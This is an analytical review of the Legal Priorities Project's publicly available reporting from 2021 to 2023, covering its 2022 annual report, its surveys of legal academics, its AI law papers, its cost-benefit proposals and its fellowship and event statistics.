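# The Legal Priorities Project and its annual reporting, 2021–2023

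## The organisation and what it reported

The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) was a small research group that asked which legal research would do most to protect future generations, and tried to do some of it. It began at Harvard Law School, introduced itself to the public in August 2020, and by 2022 had the equivalent of about six full-time staff. It is now the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) and works only on artificial intelligence.

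From 2021 to 2023, LPP wrote regularly about its own work, mostly on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's public discussion site. Only one of those posts is titled an annual report, and it covers 2022. For 2021 and 2023, readers have to piece together what LPP did from other posts, funders' records, and what LawAI has since written about its past.

### Founders and dates

Christoph Winter, an assistant professor of law at ITAM, a university in Mexico, led LPP from the start. The other founders were Eric Martínez of MIT; Cullen O'Keefe, who worked at the AI company OpenAI and had a tie to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group; and Jonas Schuett (now Jonas Freund) of Goethe University Frankfurt. Accounts of the founding differ slightly. Hear This Idea's podcast page *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021) calls Winter "the founder". *Practical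 legal analysis for AI policy*, LawAI's current description of itself, says Winter and Martínez launched the project with help from O'Keefe and Schuett.

The accounts differ more on dates. Schuett announced the Legal Priorities Project on the EA Forum on 30 August 2020, writing that the idea began in autumn 2018 in an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School. LawAI says that in 2019 Winter and Martínez met at the law school and launched the project. LPP later counted its grant applications from its "inception in late 2019". In a review of its programmes, it also mentioned an "official launch in late 2020", which is a loose description of 30 August if it means the same event.

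The two accounts are mostly consistent. By the time of the announcement, LPP had already raised two rounds of money from the donor Ben Delo, registered as a nonprofit, held a seminar at Harvard Law School and run its first summer fellowship, so it had clearly been at work for some time. The tax returns of its legal entity, collected on ProPublica's *Legal Priorities Inc* page, also begin with 2020. Most likely, the idea dates from 2018, the organisation started work in late 2019 and it went public in August 2020. But if Winter and Martínez met only in 2019, they cannot have come up with the idea together in 2018, and neither account says whose idea it was.

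In the launch post LPP also said it was considering a centre or institute at a leading American or British law school within two years. Two years later it still described itself as independent, and its staff worked remotely.

### The ideas it started from

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out which uses of money and working time do the most good, and then fund or do those things. Its members tend to rank problems before working on any, and LPP applied this approach to law. In its launch post, LPP said it would work at two levels. At the upper level it would determine which problems legal scholars ought to study, and at the lower level it would do legal research on the problems it had picked. It called both together "legal priorities research".

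LPP looked for the biggest problems in the world and asked what law could do about them. Winter tried to make this clear in his interview with Hear This Idea, because the name could suggest that LPP was looking for the biggest problems within the law, such as slow courts or badly drafted statutes. In a comment under the launch post, a reader asked why nuclear war was missing from the list of focus areas. LPP answered that it was considering the subject, but that it wanted areas that were important, tractable and neglected, and nuclear security was perhaps less neglected than the others.

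LPP also based its choices on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and so it concentrated on future generations. The usual argument for longtermism is that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so even a small improvement in their prospects could outweigh a great deal that happens today. Winter said that scholars could set priorities in legal research without holding this view, so long as they made their assumptions explicit.

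*Existential Advocacy* (Bliss, 2024) defines an existential risk as a catastrophe that would cause human extinction or permanently destroy the chance of a meaningful existence for future generations. Bliss cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of such a catastrophe over the next century at one in six. Ord's breakdown helps to explain what LPP worked on: one in ten for AI that is not aligned with human aims, one in thirty for engineered pandemics, and one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change. Bliss warns that these guesses could be wrong by several orders of magnitude in either direction, and notes that William MacAskill, another philosopher in the same circle, suggested a total that is probably below one per cent. An organisation that trusts the ranking more than the numbers will still focus most on AI and engineered pandemics.

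People can want to prevent extinction for the sake of those alive today, without being longtermists. Longtermists can also work on topics unrelated to extinction, such as constitutional rights for future generations. LPP worked on both extinction risks and other longtermist topics, and the balance between them shifted over the three years.

### Which documents cover which year

The main document for 2021 is the research agenda by Winter, Schuett and colleagues, in *Legal Priorities Research*, which LPP posted that January. Its ten authors argued that legal scholars should choose their subjects more deliberately, set out four focus areas (artificial intelligence, synthetic biology, institutional design and "meta-research") and discussed space governance and animal law as candidates for later. The agenda records what LPP planned to study, so it is poor evidence of what LPP did. In October 2021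 LPP announced a series of working papers. It reviewed the year's activities much later, in *Highlights from LPP's field-building efforts*, posted in March 2023. "Field building" is LPP's term for fellowships, events and networks that bring more people into a line of work. The review covers field building from 2020 onwards and leaves out LPP's research output and accounts.

For 2022 there is the annual report, which LPP posted on 2 May 2023.

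The record for 2023 consists of notices. In *LPP Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI 2023*, the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) invited applications, due in July, for research on how law could reduce existential risks from AI. On 26 September Maas, LPP's senior researcher on AI, announced a review of proposals for international AI institutions. A second post by Maas, *Three new reports reviewing research and concepts in advanced AI governance*, followed on 28 November, still under LPP's name. The notices show what LPP was producing and whom it wanted to recruit, but LPP does not assess how the year went in any of them.

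Web searches found no annual reports for 2021 or 2023. The EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* page, a dated list of posts about the organisation, includes only one annual report, for 2022, as does the posting history of the Legal Priorities Project's own account on the forum. LPP may still have written reports for the other two years. It restricted one version of its 2022 report to certain readers, and reports shared only in that way would not appear on a public forum.

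### The annual report for 2022

The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) opened its *Annual Report 2022* with a note that major donors and close collaborators could write in for a fuller version with "additional confidential updates". LPP did not say what the updates concerned. Major donors, who had the most influence over LPP's budget, could therefore judge the organisation on information that the public did not have.

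A summary follows, half of it on 2022 and half on plans for 2023. Its leading claim is that research output per full-time equivalent (FTE) was "high to very high". An FTE is a unit of staff time in which two half-time workers count as one. The introduction then restates the mission, in different words from those used at the launch. In 2020, LPP's mission was research on the world's most pressing problems, which "currently" led it to future generations. In the 2022 report, the mission was research that reduces existential risk and helps future generations to flourish. The focus on future generations, previously a provisional result of LPP's ranking, was now part of its stated purpose.

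LPP's core team, including employees and heavily involved contractors, was 6.1 FTE in 2022. Of these, 3.6 worked on research, 1.1 on field building, and 1.4 on operations and management. The team was 6.7 FTE on 1 January 2023. Four people joined in 2022: Matthijs Maas for law and AI, José Jaime Villalobos for international law, Laurens Prins as head of legal strategies, and Mackenzie Arnold as head of strategy and community building. Arnold was on leave for a judicial clerkship when the report came out. Schuett left for GovAI but stayed on the board.

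The research pages list papers, blog posts and internal projects, with LPP's assessment of them. LPP named hiring senior researchers as its main bottleneck. It had advertised three permanent positions and a visiting one, received 79 applications, 38 of them from full, associate or assistant professors, and made a single offer, to Maas. It explained that most applicants were still very new to its priorities. Maas, like Villalobos, had been one of its summer fellows in 2021, and so was already familiar with those priorities. A group trying to found a field will almost inevitably have this difficulty, which partly explains why LPP spent scarce staff time on teaching.

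The long section on field building covers that teaching, a conference and a writing competition, and includes application statistics and many comments from participants. A shorter list of "key organizational successes" follows. Some of these concern research and events, and the rest concern the health of the organisation. LPP reported that morale was "very high" at the end of the year and that operations were running smoothly. Five team members had newborn children in 2022, and LPP gave them parental leave or other support.

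LPP then listed ten issues and mistakes, some of them only potential. Money for the summer institute arrived in late April, which left very little time to organise it. Discussions of the theory of change, LPP's account of how its activities would lead to the results it wanted, went on for months and sometimes left staff unsure how their own goals fitted in. LPP repeatedly postponed an update to the research agenda, which distressed its authors. It let two part-time employees go soon after hiring them. It also thought its conference might have been too broad. These admissions are specific, and an organisation that only wanted to look good would have left several of them out. Nearly all of them are about management. The only one about results is that the writing competition might have less effect than LPP had hoped because of its timing. The list didn't include any research that had turned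 out to be wrong or that nobody used.

Much of the rest of the report covers LPP's priorities for 2023. LPP said it revised its plans in response to its own evaluations, changes in the world and new findings from others who study priorities, and that all of these were now reasons to focus on AI. The report appeared in May, so LPP could cite OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and the plans reflect what it knew four months into the year they covered. LPP was cautious about policy work. It would supply research to efforts that others had already begun rather than launch its own, and would take part directly only where the potential benefit was high and the risk of doing harm, for instance by polarising a debate, was low.

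In the last part, LPP asked for at least $1.1 million to keep going for another year. It invited donations by bank transfer, in shares or in cryptocurrency, as well as free legal advice and suggestions for improvement.

### The board and the limits of self-reporting

LPP's board consisted of its four founders (Winter, Martínez, O'Keefe and Schuett) and Jade Leung, who joined in 2022. Winter and Martínez worked for LPP itself, while O'Keefe and Leung worked at OpenAI and Schuett at GovAI, both of which were active in the field that LPP was moving into. These ties gave a group of six access to people who knew the AI industry well. They also created a potential conflict of interest, since one of the projects planned for 2023 was a paper on whether existing law already obliges AI developers to carry out safety evaluations. LPP listed the directors' affiliations but did not explain how the board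 would handle research that bore on a director's employer. Nothing in the record suggests that OpenAI influenced LPP's conclusions, but readers cannot check this from the public report.

LPP did not mention any outside reviewer of the report. It thanked nine people for reading parts of the text. Seven were directors or staff hired that year, Bliss was a researcher in residence, and Suzanne Van Arsdale had co-written the research agenda.

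LPP chose to report output per FTE, but its 2022 figure is an imperfect measure of the team's productivity that year. The accepted papers it counts include two book chapters that Maas had mostly written before joining, and a third that dates mainly from 2021. LPP disclosed this in its list of papers but did not adjust the headline figure. It also wrote that its output was much higher than that of typical legal research groups of similar size, based on "our experience". It named no other group and gave no numbers, so the comparison is an opinion, possibly a correct one, from people with a stake in the answer.

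LPP collected participants' ratings itself, in most cases anonymously and straight after an event, when goodwill tends to be highest. It asked the 2020 fellows how much they had enjoyed the programme, on a scale of one to seven; the 2021 fellows whether they were glad to have taken part, on a scale of one to five; and people at the 2022 events how likely they were to recommend them, on a scale of one to ten. Because the questions and scales changed, the ratings cannot show a trend. LPP also did not report how many people had answered. To its credit, it asked again four months after the summer institute, which many organisations of its size never do, but it published only "some" of the replies.

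Other parts of the report are better supported. Anyone can look up a published article or a book contract with Oxford University Press. Application numbers are harder to confirm, but LPP broke them down by degree and rank in enough detail that it seems very unlikely to have invented them. The claims about influence are the weakest. LPP reported positive feedback from policymakers "in multiple jurisdictions" but named neither the policymakers nor the jurisdictions.

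Bliss's study is the closest thing to an outside view of LPP. It draws on 53 interviews and an ethnography, for which Bliss observed the group at work over time. Although the University of Denver paid for the study, LPP granted the access, Bliss spent a year at LPP as a senior research fellow, and LPP counted the resulting article among its own publications for 2022. The study is valuable for understanding how LPP's people thought and argued, but it is only a partly independent check on what they achieved.

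## Research, from future generations to AI law

Readers can judge much of LPP's research from the papers themselves rather than from LPP's own assessment. Between 2021 and 2023, the main research question changed from whether the law should protect people who do not exist yet to what the law should do about advanced AI. The January 2021 research agenda allowed for both questions.

### The research agenda

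The agenda's introduction and its chapter on AI appear in the US National Academies' *Charting a Responsible Future in AI and Biosecurity* (2023), a briefing packet for two webinars. In the introduction, Winter and colleagues argued that some technologies now threaten the existence of future generations, that political and economic systems do not represent those generations, and that a few of the risks are much greater than the rest. If so, they wrote, a legal scholar's choice of subject is one of the most important factors in how much good the research does.

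They also argued that scholars had neglected the most important subjects. In the AI chapter they found "surprisingly little" legal research on the long-term implications of AI and listed eight exceptions. O'Keefe or Maas wrote or co-wrote seven of them. O'Keefe had co-founded LPP and Maas would join it in 2022, so nearly all the listed work came from LPP's own circle. The neglect was probably real, but the list is weak evidence for it, because people tend to know their own work best.

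The agenda sets out criteria for choosing projects under uncertainty about both facts and values, and applies them to four focus areas. It presents the criteria as open to revision and acknowledges that a good deal of uncertainty would remain. The AI chapter divides existential risks into accidents, deliberate misuse and "structural" risks, such as those from competition between states or companies. Its legal questions are often concrete. One is whether European safety rules would spread to the rest of the world or countries would compete by lowering their standards. Another is whether criminal law already punishes people who raise the risk of a catastrophic accident. A third is when it would be better for governments not to know that someone is developing an advanced system.

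Synthetic biology raised similar questions about laboratory accidents and engineered diseases. Institutional design concerned how courts, legislatures and agencies could take the distant future into account. Meta-research covered the choice of topics, for example whether a given problem calls for national, international or comparative law.

The agenda left space governance and animal law for later, because LPP had not yet compared them closely enough with the other areas. In the chapter on animals, Winter and colleagues called it a mistake "in both directions" that hardly any animal lawyers thought about the long term and hardly any longtermists thought about other species.

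### What law professors think

LPP's best-known empirical work from this period is *Protecting Future Generations*, Martínez and Winter's survey of 516 legal academics. According to Riley Harris's summary for the EA Forum, the respondents came from leading universities in English-speaking and common-law countries. Of the respondents, 88.6% were professors and 80.4% were at least somewhat liberal. Only 9.3% came from Asia and 5.2% from Africa.

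*Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Martínez and Winter, 2022) describes a survey in which respondents rated, from 0 to 100, how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of various groups, and then how much it should. The groups included people alive now, people living more than 100 years from now, animals, the environment and AI. For people in the far future, the desired level was about three times the perceived current level, and roughly equal to the protection respondents thought living people already had. The gap between desired and perceived protection was larger for this group than for any other.

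Among respondents, 74.5% agreed that the law offers feasible and predictable ways to influence the future at least 100 years from now, and 40.9% agreed that it does so for the future at least 1,000 years from now. A review on the Environmental Law Institute's website breaks down the survey answers by area of law.

| Area of law | Agree, 100+ years (%) | Agree, 1,000+ years (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 86 | 55 |
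| Constitutional | 82 | 43 |
| Property | 78 | 44 |
| International | 77 | 47 |
| Tort | 73 | 33 |
| Administrative | 72 | 37 |
| Contract | 64 | 33 |
| Criminal | 63 | 32 |
| Law in general | 74.5 | 40.9 |

Four of the eight areas of law scored higher than law in general over both periods. This is odd, because anyone who thinks that environmental law can influence the distant future must also think that law can. If the same people answered both questions, at least 11 in 100 contradicted themselves about the next century and beyond. Winter told Hear This Idea that this might be a case of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific claim more likely than the general claim that it implies. Harris suggests that the abstract question led respondents to underestimate the law's influence. Either way, the answers depend quite heavily on how specific the question is, so the percentages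 are less precise than they look.

According to the Environmental Law Institute, 84% of respondents saw feasible legal ways to influence the long-term future on climate change, 66% on nuclear war and 65% on biological risks. AI came last of the seven subjects, at 56%. Winter attributed this to people knowing much more about how to limit climate change than about how to make AI safe. That is plausible, but the result was still awkward for LPP because it moved towards AI, the subject on which the experts in its own survey had least confidence in the law.

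The survey is good evidence of what these academics would say if asked, and LPP could reasonably conclude that its concerns would not strike most of them as absurd. It is weaker evidence that the law can do what they think it can, because law professors have spent their careers on the law and may overrate it, and few of them have any practice in forecasting a statute's effects a century ahead. Martínez and Winter accepted part of this criticism and suggested surveying forecasters as well.

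The survey results also don't establish what the law is. Of the respondents, 51% saw a reasonable basis in existing doctrine for people living more than 100 years from now to have standing, the right to bring a case, and 68% saw one for people living within the next 100 years. But a reasonable argument can still lose, and Harris points out that the opposing arguments may be equally strong. The case law itself is in dispute. Harris writes that courts have never allowed future generations to sue, a claim repeated in the paper's abstract. However, the Environmental Law Institute's reviewer names cases in the Philippines and Pakistan in which courts did grant them standing, and two more, in Chile and the Netherlands, that some lawyers read the same way. The journal *Transnational Environmental Law* later devoted a symposium to such cases, and its editorial, *Transnational Environmental Law and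 the Future*, describes judicial recognition of future generations as rising but "inconsistent".

In 2022, Martínez and Winter added a survey of more than 1,000 American adults, with similar results, and drew a much stronger conclusion, calling legal longtermism "a democratic mandate". This goes too far. Respondents rated each group's protection on a scale without having to trade one group's protection against another's, so they could ask for more for everybody, and more or less did. They still wanted more protection for living people than for future ones. People can also want better protection for the far future without being longtermists.

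A later study, Martínez and Winter's *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025), partly answers the objection about costs. In it, 2,938 people in ten countries answered questions, some of which asked them to choose between present and future people. Participants put future people first in some of the lawmaking scenarios. LPP counted the chapter among its publications for 2022, when the publisher had accepted it.

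LPP later described its surveys of law professors as "field-building inspired research" in its 2022 annual report, and planned to do less such research. The surveys were partly meant to get academics to consider legal longtermism, which helps explain why their authors presented the data so enthusiastically, though it does not make the data wrong.

### An objection from a reader

Published criticism of legal longtermism from these years is scarce. The most direct example is a pseudonymous reader's comment on Martínez and Winter's 2022 article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law forum. Neither replied there, but some of what Winter had said the year before is relevant to the criticism.

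The reader first argued that nobody can foresee the future well enough to legislate for it, so a law meant to help might do harm. The reader added that a legislature that cannot define a violation can only issue mission statements, and gave the example of Article 20a of the German constitution, which commits the state to protecting the natural foundations of life for future generations. Winter, by contrast, had told Hear This Idea that the German and Brazilian constitutions were good examples of the strongest protection future generations have in practice. He was much less impressed by provisions that set up special institutions. Nigeria and South Sudan wrote funds for future generations into their constitutions but never created them.

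The second point was that moral opinion changes and the law usually follows it late. A statute that protects today's idea of a good future may therefore protect something that future people do not want. Winter preferred broad constitutional norms partly because judges can reinterpret them as moral views develop, but the reader thought such norms were unenforceable. Legal longtermists therefore have to trade off precise rules, which courts can apply but which may become outdated, against vague ones, which stay relevant longer but give courts little to apply. The objection is weaker against laws that aim to prevent extinction, because future people will need to exist whatever they value.

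The reader also called law a fundamentally retrospective discipline, but Winter has the stronger argument. Courts can punish people for creating a risk without waiting for the harm. Some criminal codes, for example, punish a person who sets fire to a house even if it turns out to be empty, because someone might have been inside.

Legal protections for future generations are still far from being realized in practice. According to Winter, 81 constitutions protect future generations, but the average constitution lasts only 16 years. *Protecting Future People's Future* (2024), a later academic article, similarly finds that constitutions and treaties mention the future more often than ever, but that their promises "remain unfulfilled".

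### Papers on AI

LPP worked on AI from the beginning. The Institute for Law & AI lists Winter's paper on AI judges under March 2021 and Schuett's *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* under August 2021.

Schuett argued that lawmakers should not use the term "artificial intelligence" to define what a regulation covers. A legal definition should include the systems that need regulating, exclude the rest, and be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible enough to accommodate technical change. Existing definitions of AI do not meet the most important of these requirements. Schuett proposed that lawmakers instead start from the risks they want to reduce and describe what causes them, whether that is how a system works, what people use it for or what it can do.

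None of these descriptions is enough on its own. A rule for every system that learns by trial and error would cover harmless game-playing programs, and a rule for every machine that can physically move things would cover vending machines. Schuett therefore recommended combining them, as in a rule for facial recognition systems trained on labelled examples and used by police. He thought the European Union's draft AI Act already worked roughly like this, since it paired a list of techniques with a list of high-risk uses.

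The argument is convincing for ordinary software but less so for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Schuett expected any definition of general intelligence to be too vague for a statute, so he proposed regulating abilities that might lead to it, such as "recursive self-improvement". He defined this as an agent's ability to improve its own performance iteratively. But a chess program that gets better by playing against itself fits that definition, so the definition seems to fail the test he had applied to others.

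The paper reached readers outside LPP's circle when the National Academies reprinted it in a reading packet, where it and the excerpts from the agenda make up the entire section on legal considerations. Most working papers don't achieve that much, but inclusion does not show that the paper changed anyone's decision.

In *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, Winter compared AI with human judges on equal treatment, transparency and judicial independence. He argued that developers had already built systems that would treat people more equally than judges do, though courts had not adopted them. Such systems can be hard to understand, but a government that sets one up has to choose openly between competing aims, while human judges can leave that choice unstated. Winter was most worried about independence. If decisions move from many judges to a system that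 someone else designs and maintains, the separation of powers may weaken, and he did not claim to know how to prevent this. The agenda includes a related danger, that an AI judiciary could lock in the values of its time and become very hard to change.

In September 2021, O'Keefe took up a narrower problem. AI companies that agree not to build unsafe systems may break antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors from agreeing on what they will not sell. O'Keefe suggested that a professional body for engineers could adopt a ban on such systems as an ethical standard, and that American courts might then weigh the ban's benefits against its harm to competition. He said lawyers could reasonably make this argument, but did not predict that they would win.

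After Maas joined in 2022, LPP wrote more about strategy. Maas studied cases of societies holding back a technology, and planned a handbook of 15 approaches to governing transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Each entry was to explain how the approach might succeed, with historical cases for and against it. Two background reports would accompany it, one on definitions and one on the literature.

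Both of these appeared in 2023, as *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* in October and *Advanced AI Governance* in November. *International AI Institutions*, by Maas and Villalobos, had come out that September. The Institute for Law & AI's list for September 2023 to August 2024 includes all three reports but no handbook. The three are literature reviews that help newcomers and policymakers navigate a scattered field. They don't answer the harder question of what governments should choose, which the handbook was meant to help with.

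### The Most Important Case Hypothesis

LPP also wanted a way to compare laws by their effect on existential risk. In its annual report, it proposed the Most Important Case Hypothesis, the idea that most of a law's total effect on society may depend on how well it handles a few extremely important cases rather than on its average performance. If that is true, researchers can skip most of a law's effects, identify the scenario that matters most and ask forecasters how much the law would change that scenario's probability.

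To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening in the next ten years. Law A, a strict licensing rule, lowers that chance to 0.9% but has a net cost of $20 billion in ordinary cases. Law B brings improvements worth $30 billion in ordinary cases and has no effect on the catastrophe. Law A reduces the probability of a $100 trillion loss by one in a thousand, which is worth $100 billion. Subtracting its $20 billion net cost leaves Law A worth $80 billion, compared with $30 billion for Law B, even though Law A does worse in ordinary cases.

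But the one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess. The next table, also with invented numbers, shows what happens to Law A when only that guess changes.

| Law A's effect on the risk (percentage points) | Worth of that effect (billion dollars) | Net value of Law A (billion dollars) | Better law |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | +100 | +80 | A |
| −0.05 | +50 | +30 | Equal |
| −0.01 | +10 | −10 | B |
| +0.01 | −10 | −30 | B |

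In the last row, Law A backfires slightly, perhaps because it drives developers to countries with weaker rules. The right choice depends on whether the law lowers the risk by more or less than five in ten thousand, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that. Forecasters become reliable by making many predictions and finding out which were right, which they can't do for a catastrophe that happens at most once.

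A larger loss makes this problem worse. LPP had in mind a longtermist cost-benefit analysis, without the usual discounting of future benefits, so the loss could be far greater than 100 trillion dollars. If it is a thousand times greater, a one-in-two-million change in the risk is enough to decide between the two laws. The ordinary effects, which economists can at least estimate, then hardly matter, and the choice depends almost entirely on a number that nobody can check. In their 2021 agenda, Winter and colleagues had advised readers not to put too much emphasis on precise estimates of existential risk, but the hypothesis is hard to use without even more precise ones.

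LPP called its definition tentative, said the hypothesis might fail entirely, and expected to spend most of its time on more traditional legal analysis. It also ran a writing competition on catastrophic risk in cost-benefit analysis. The idea is probably more useful as a habit than as a calculation. A lawyer drafting a rule on AI should ask how the rule would work in the worst plausible case, which doesn't require putting a number on it.

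### Policy work

In 2022 LPP did research for three policy efforts: a British bill on the wellbeing of future generations, a United Nations declaration on the same subject, and the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations. LPP was most excited about the Maastricht Principles. It described them as a single document that would bring together states' existing duties under international law, including duties to give early warning of disasters and to reduce risks from nuclear weapons, biological weapons, unaligned AI and totalitarianism.

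LPP wrote this while the principles were still forthcoming, so its list describes what it expected them to contain. It also said that its research had informed the principles, but it had not published that research, and readers cannot trace any passage back to it. Such principles do not bind states by themselves, but they matter if courts and governments later accept them as a fair account of existing law. Villalobos, Maas and Winter were meanwhile writing a paper with a similar aim, arguing that international law already obliges states to reduce existential risk.

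### How much LPP published, and who wrote it

LPP's headline figure for 2022 was seven accepted papers from 3.6 FTE researchers, which works out to 1.9 per researcher. Its own lists match this total, with two journal articles and five book chapters. Three of the chapters were written mainly in 2021 or before Maas joined. Excluding them leaves four papers, or 1.1 per researcher.

Even the lower figure may be too high. One of the four is Bliss's article, and LPP did not say whether the 3.6 FTE included Bliss. If not, the rate for LPP's own team falls to about 0.8. Another, Martínez and Winter's *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations* (2023), mostly brings together results from surveys they had already done. In LPP's favor, journals were still considering two papers from 2022 at the end of the year, and some of the team had only just arrived. About one accepted paper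 per researcher is a respectable rate for a new group that also ran events, but it does not support LPP's claim to have published "much" more than similar groups.

The work also depended on very few people. Winter, Martínez or Maas wrote or co-wrote six of the seven papers. The search for senior researchers drew 79 applications but led to one hire, which did little to change that. A separate form for people interested in research posts drew 59 responses and led to no hires, though LPP said it resulted in some collaborations.

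LPP had chosen to look for people who already knew its priorities. It might have filled more posts by hiring for legal skill and teaching those priorities on the job, but this would have required more training, and its staff might have agreed less about priorities. LPP planned no formal hiring rounds for 2023, although it still hoped to find a senior researcher in American law to work on AI.

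## Fellowships, events and the writing competition

LPP struggled to hire senior researchers who already shared its priorities, so it tried to train younger ones. It also ran events for students and academics, and a writing competition that paid outsiders to work on a question it cared about.

### The Summer Research Fellowship

The fellowship was the oldest of these programmes. According to the Legal Priorities Project's (LPP's) review of field building, fellows were law students, doctoral candidates and postdocs who did research for 8 to 10 weeks, each supervised by a more senior researcher. In 2020 and 2021, LPP encouraged applicants to propose a topic, and most fellows worked on their proposed topic. Research topics in 2021 included lawsuits as a way to reduce existential risk, the economic regulation of AI, and legal responses to extreme climate change.

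LPP received 72 applications in 2020 and took six fellows. In 2021 it received 148 and took 15, from ten countries. The share of applicants from the world's top 20 law schools fell from 63% (about 45 people) to 24% (about 36), so all of the growth came from other universities. This shift suited a group that wanted a worldwide field, and it may only mean that news of the first fellowship had spread mainly among LPP's founders' contacts.

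The review lists no research fellowship for 2022. For later years, LPP decided that fellows would choose from a list of topics drawn up by LPP and partner organisations, so that decision-makers would be more likely to use the results. It also planned to take only five to ten people and supervise them more closely. Applicants had previously brought their own topics, which had produced some work LPP could use. The 2021 project on lawsuits, for example, later informed its research on biological risks. But LPP was small and had firm views on what mattered most, so it had an obvious reason to stop funding whatever applicants proposed.

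In 2023 LPP restricted the fellowship to AI, apart from exceptional proposals on other existential risks. It offered $10,000 for 8 to 12 weeks of remote work between July and October. The suggested topics included developers' liability for harm, First Amendment limits on AI regulation, and the design of an international AI organisation. Applicants needed no experience of AI, and the first stage required only a CV and four short answers.

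The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) later reported 864 applications for this fellowship, almost six times as many as in 2021. ChatGPT, the stipend and the short form could each explain part of the increase. LPP did not say in its posts how many fellows it took. If it kept to its plan of five to ten, it accepted roughly one in 90 to one in 170 applicants.

A reader objected that the call for fellowship applications, with its deadline of 6 July, came too late. The reader wrote that students at good law schools settle their summer plans well before late June, so LPP was probably losing applicants and perhaps quality. LPP agreed, but explained that the funder would pay only if LPP found suitable people, so a failed search would have wasted little more than some time. It added that the fellowship was also open to people outside American law schools, and that a success would make early funding easier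 to get in future.

LPP received 864 applications, enough to resolve the reader's concern about numbers but not the concern about who would apply. Only 122 applications (14%) came from the United States, just as LPP was turning towards American law. That was still plenty for ten places, but students who had already accepted good offers, the group the reader had in mind, would not appear in the count. The next call, for the Institute for Law & AI's Summer Research Fellowship, closed on 16 February 2024, almost five months earlier in the year than the previous one.

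### The Summer Institute

LPP created the Legal Priorities Summer Institute to reach more people, and people less familiar with its ideas. In September 2022, 35 students and early-career professionals from 18 countries met in Oxford for a week. They heard talks on AI governance, catastrophic climate change and lawsuits over biological risks, and attended a workshop run by an adviser from 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation. They gave an average score of 9.1 out of 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend the week to a colleague.

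The event in Oxford drew 473 applicants. The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) noted in its annual report that 113 of them came from the world's top five law schools. Of those 113, 94 were from Oxford and 19 were from the other four schools, so the figure is better evidence of local interest than of LPP's appeal to elite law students worldwide.

LPP also reported how many applicants and participants were new to longtermism or had very little previous exposure to it.

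| Previous exposure to longtermism | Applicants | Participants | Share who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or very little | 402 | 14 | 3.5% |
| More | 71 | 21 | 29.6% |
| Total | 473 | 35 | 7.4% |

Applicants who already knew something about longtermism were more than eight times as likely to take part as those who did not. If the 35 participants had matched the applicant pool, about 30 of them would have been new to longtermism.

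The reason is not clear from these numbers. LPP may have preferred people who seemed likely to work in the field, or it may have judged every application on its merits and people who had read about the subject wrote better ones. Newcomers may also have been younger on average, as almost half of all applicants were undergraduates.

LPP said it had the money for more participants and lacked only staff and space. It gave 21 of its 35 scarce places to the people who least needed an introduction. Newcomers can learn from such people, and choosing them makes sense as a way to find future colleagues, but it wasted much of the interest LPP had attracted if the aim was to reach a new audience.

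The 388 newcomers who applied but did not attend were perhaps the bigger missed opportunity. LPP admitted it lacked the capacity to follow up closely with participants or other applicants. Anyone could join its online network, which had about 300 members at the end of 2022, or subscribe to its newsletter, which had about 1,000 subscribers. LPP did not report how many rejected applicants did either. It paused its other outreach after September because it lacked staff.

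### The writing competition

US federal agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations before issuing them, following White House budget office guidance called Circular A-4. The Biden administration ordered a review of this process in 2021, and the Legal Priorities Project saw a chance to get catastrophic risks and future generations into the guidance. In mid-2022 it offered up to $72,500 in prizes for practical proposals.

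Only US residents could enter, and they had to submit wording that the government could adopt, along with an essay of up to 10,000 words. LPP discouraged them from arguing about the general discount rate, which determines how much less a future benefit counts than a present one, because scholars had already debated it at length. Prizes ran from $2,500 to $30,000, and finalists could win another $10,000 if the revised circular cited them or adopted most of their wording.

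The Legal Priorities Project's *Announcing the winners of LPP’s writing competition* names three judges: the law professors Benjamin Eidelson and Arden Rowell, and Rich Theroux, a retired senior economist from the office that reviews federal regulations. They gave prizes to six papers. The winner, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, was a former LPP summer fellow, but LPP had anonymised the entries and kept its own staff out of the judging.

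*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) proposed amending Circular A-4 to have agencies quantify catastrophic risks. It also proposed a set of non-binding principles and an executive order under which agencies would report each year on the catastrophic risks relevant to their work. The main alternative to quantifying such risks is the precautionary principle, which roughly says that governments should act against extreme threats even when nobody can estimate how likely they are. Phillips-Robins replied that officials cannot avoid estimating, because any policy, including doing nothing, assumes some probability of disaster.

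Phillips-Robins also argued that the precautionary principle often offers bad guidance or none. One version requires governments to reject whichever option has the worst possible outcome. Under this rule, a regulator would have to ban a new heart drug that will almost certainly save thousands of lives if there is a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious danger to the millions who will take it. The same rule is useless against pandemics, because every available policy leaves some chance of the worst case. Research on new pathogens might prevent a pandemic or start one, so caution is a reason both for and against it.

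The second argument is stronger than the first. The need to choose shows that officials act as if they had a probability in mind, but not that the probability is reliable. Phillips-Robins accepted that numbers alone could mislead. In pandemics, for example, a few of the deadliest outbreaks cause most of the harm, so an estimate of the average harm depends on the extreme events people know least about. And if extinction is bad enough, a tiny and uncertain chance of preventing it will outweigh a programme that is almost certain to save thousands of lives.

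Phillips-Robins therefore wanted agencies to make a convincing argument in words alongside the calculation. The paper has no rule for what to do when the two conflict. The argument in words also depends on the same fallible intuitions that Phillips-Robins criticised in defenders of the precautionary principle. But the warning is sound, and it applies equally to LPP's own Most Important Case Hypothesis, published eight months later.

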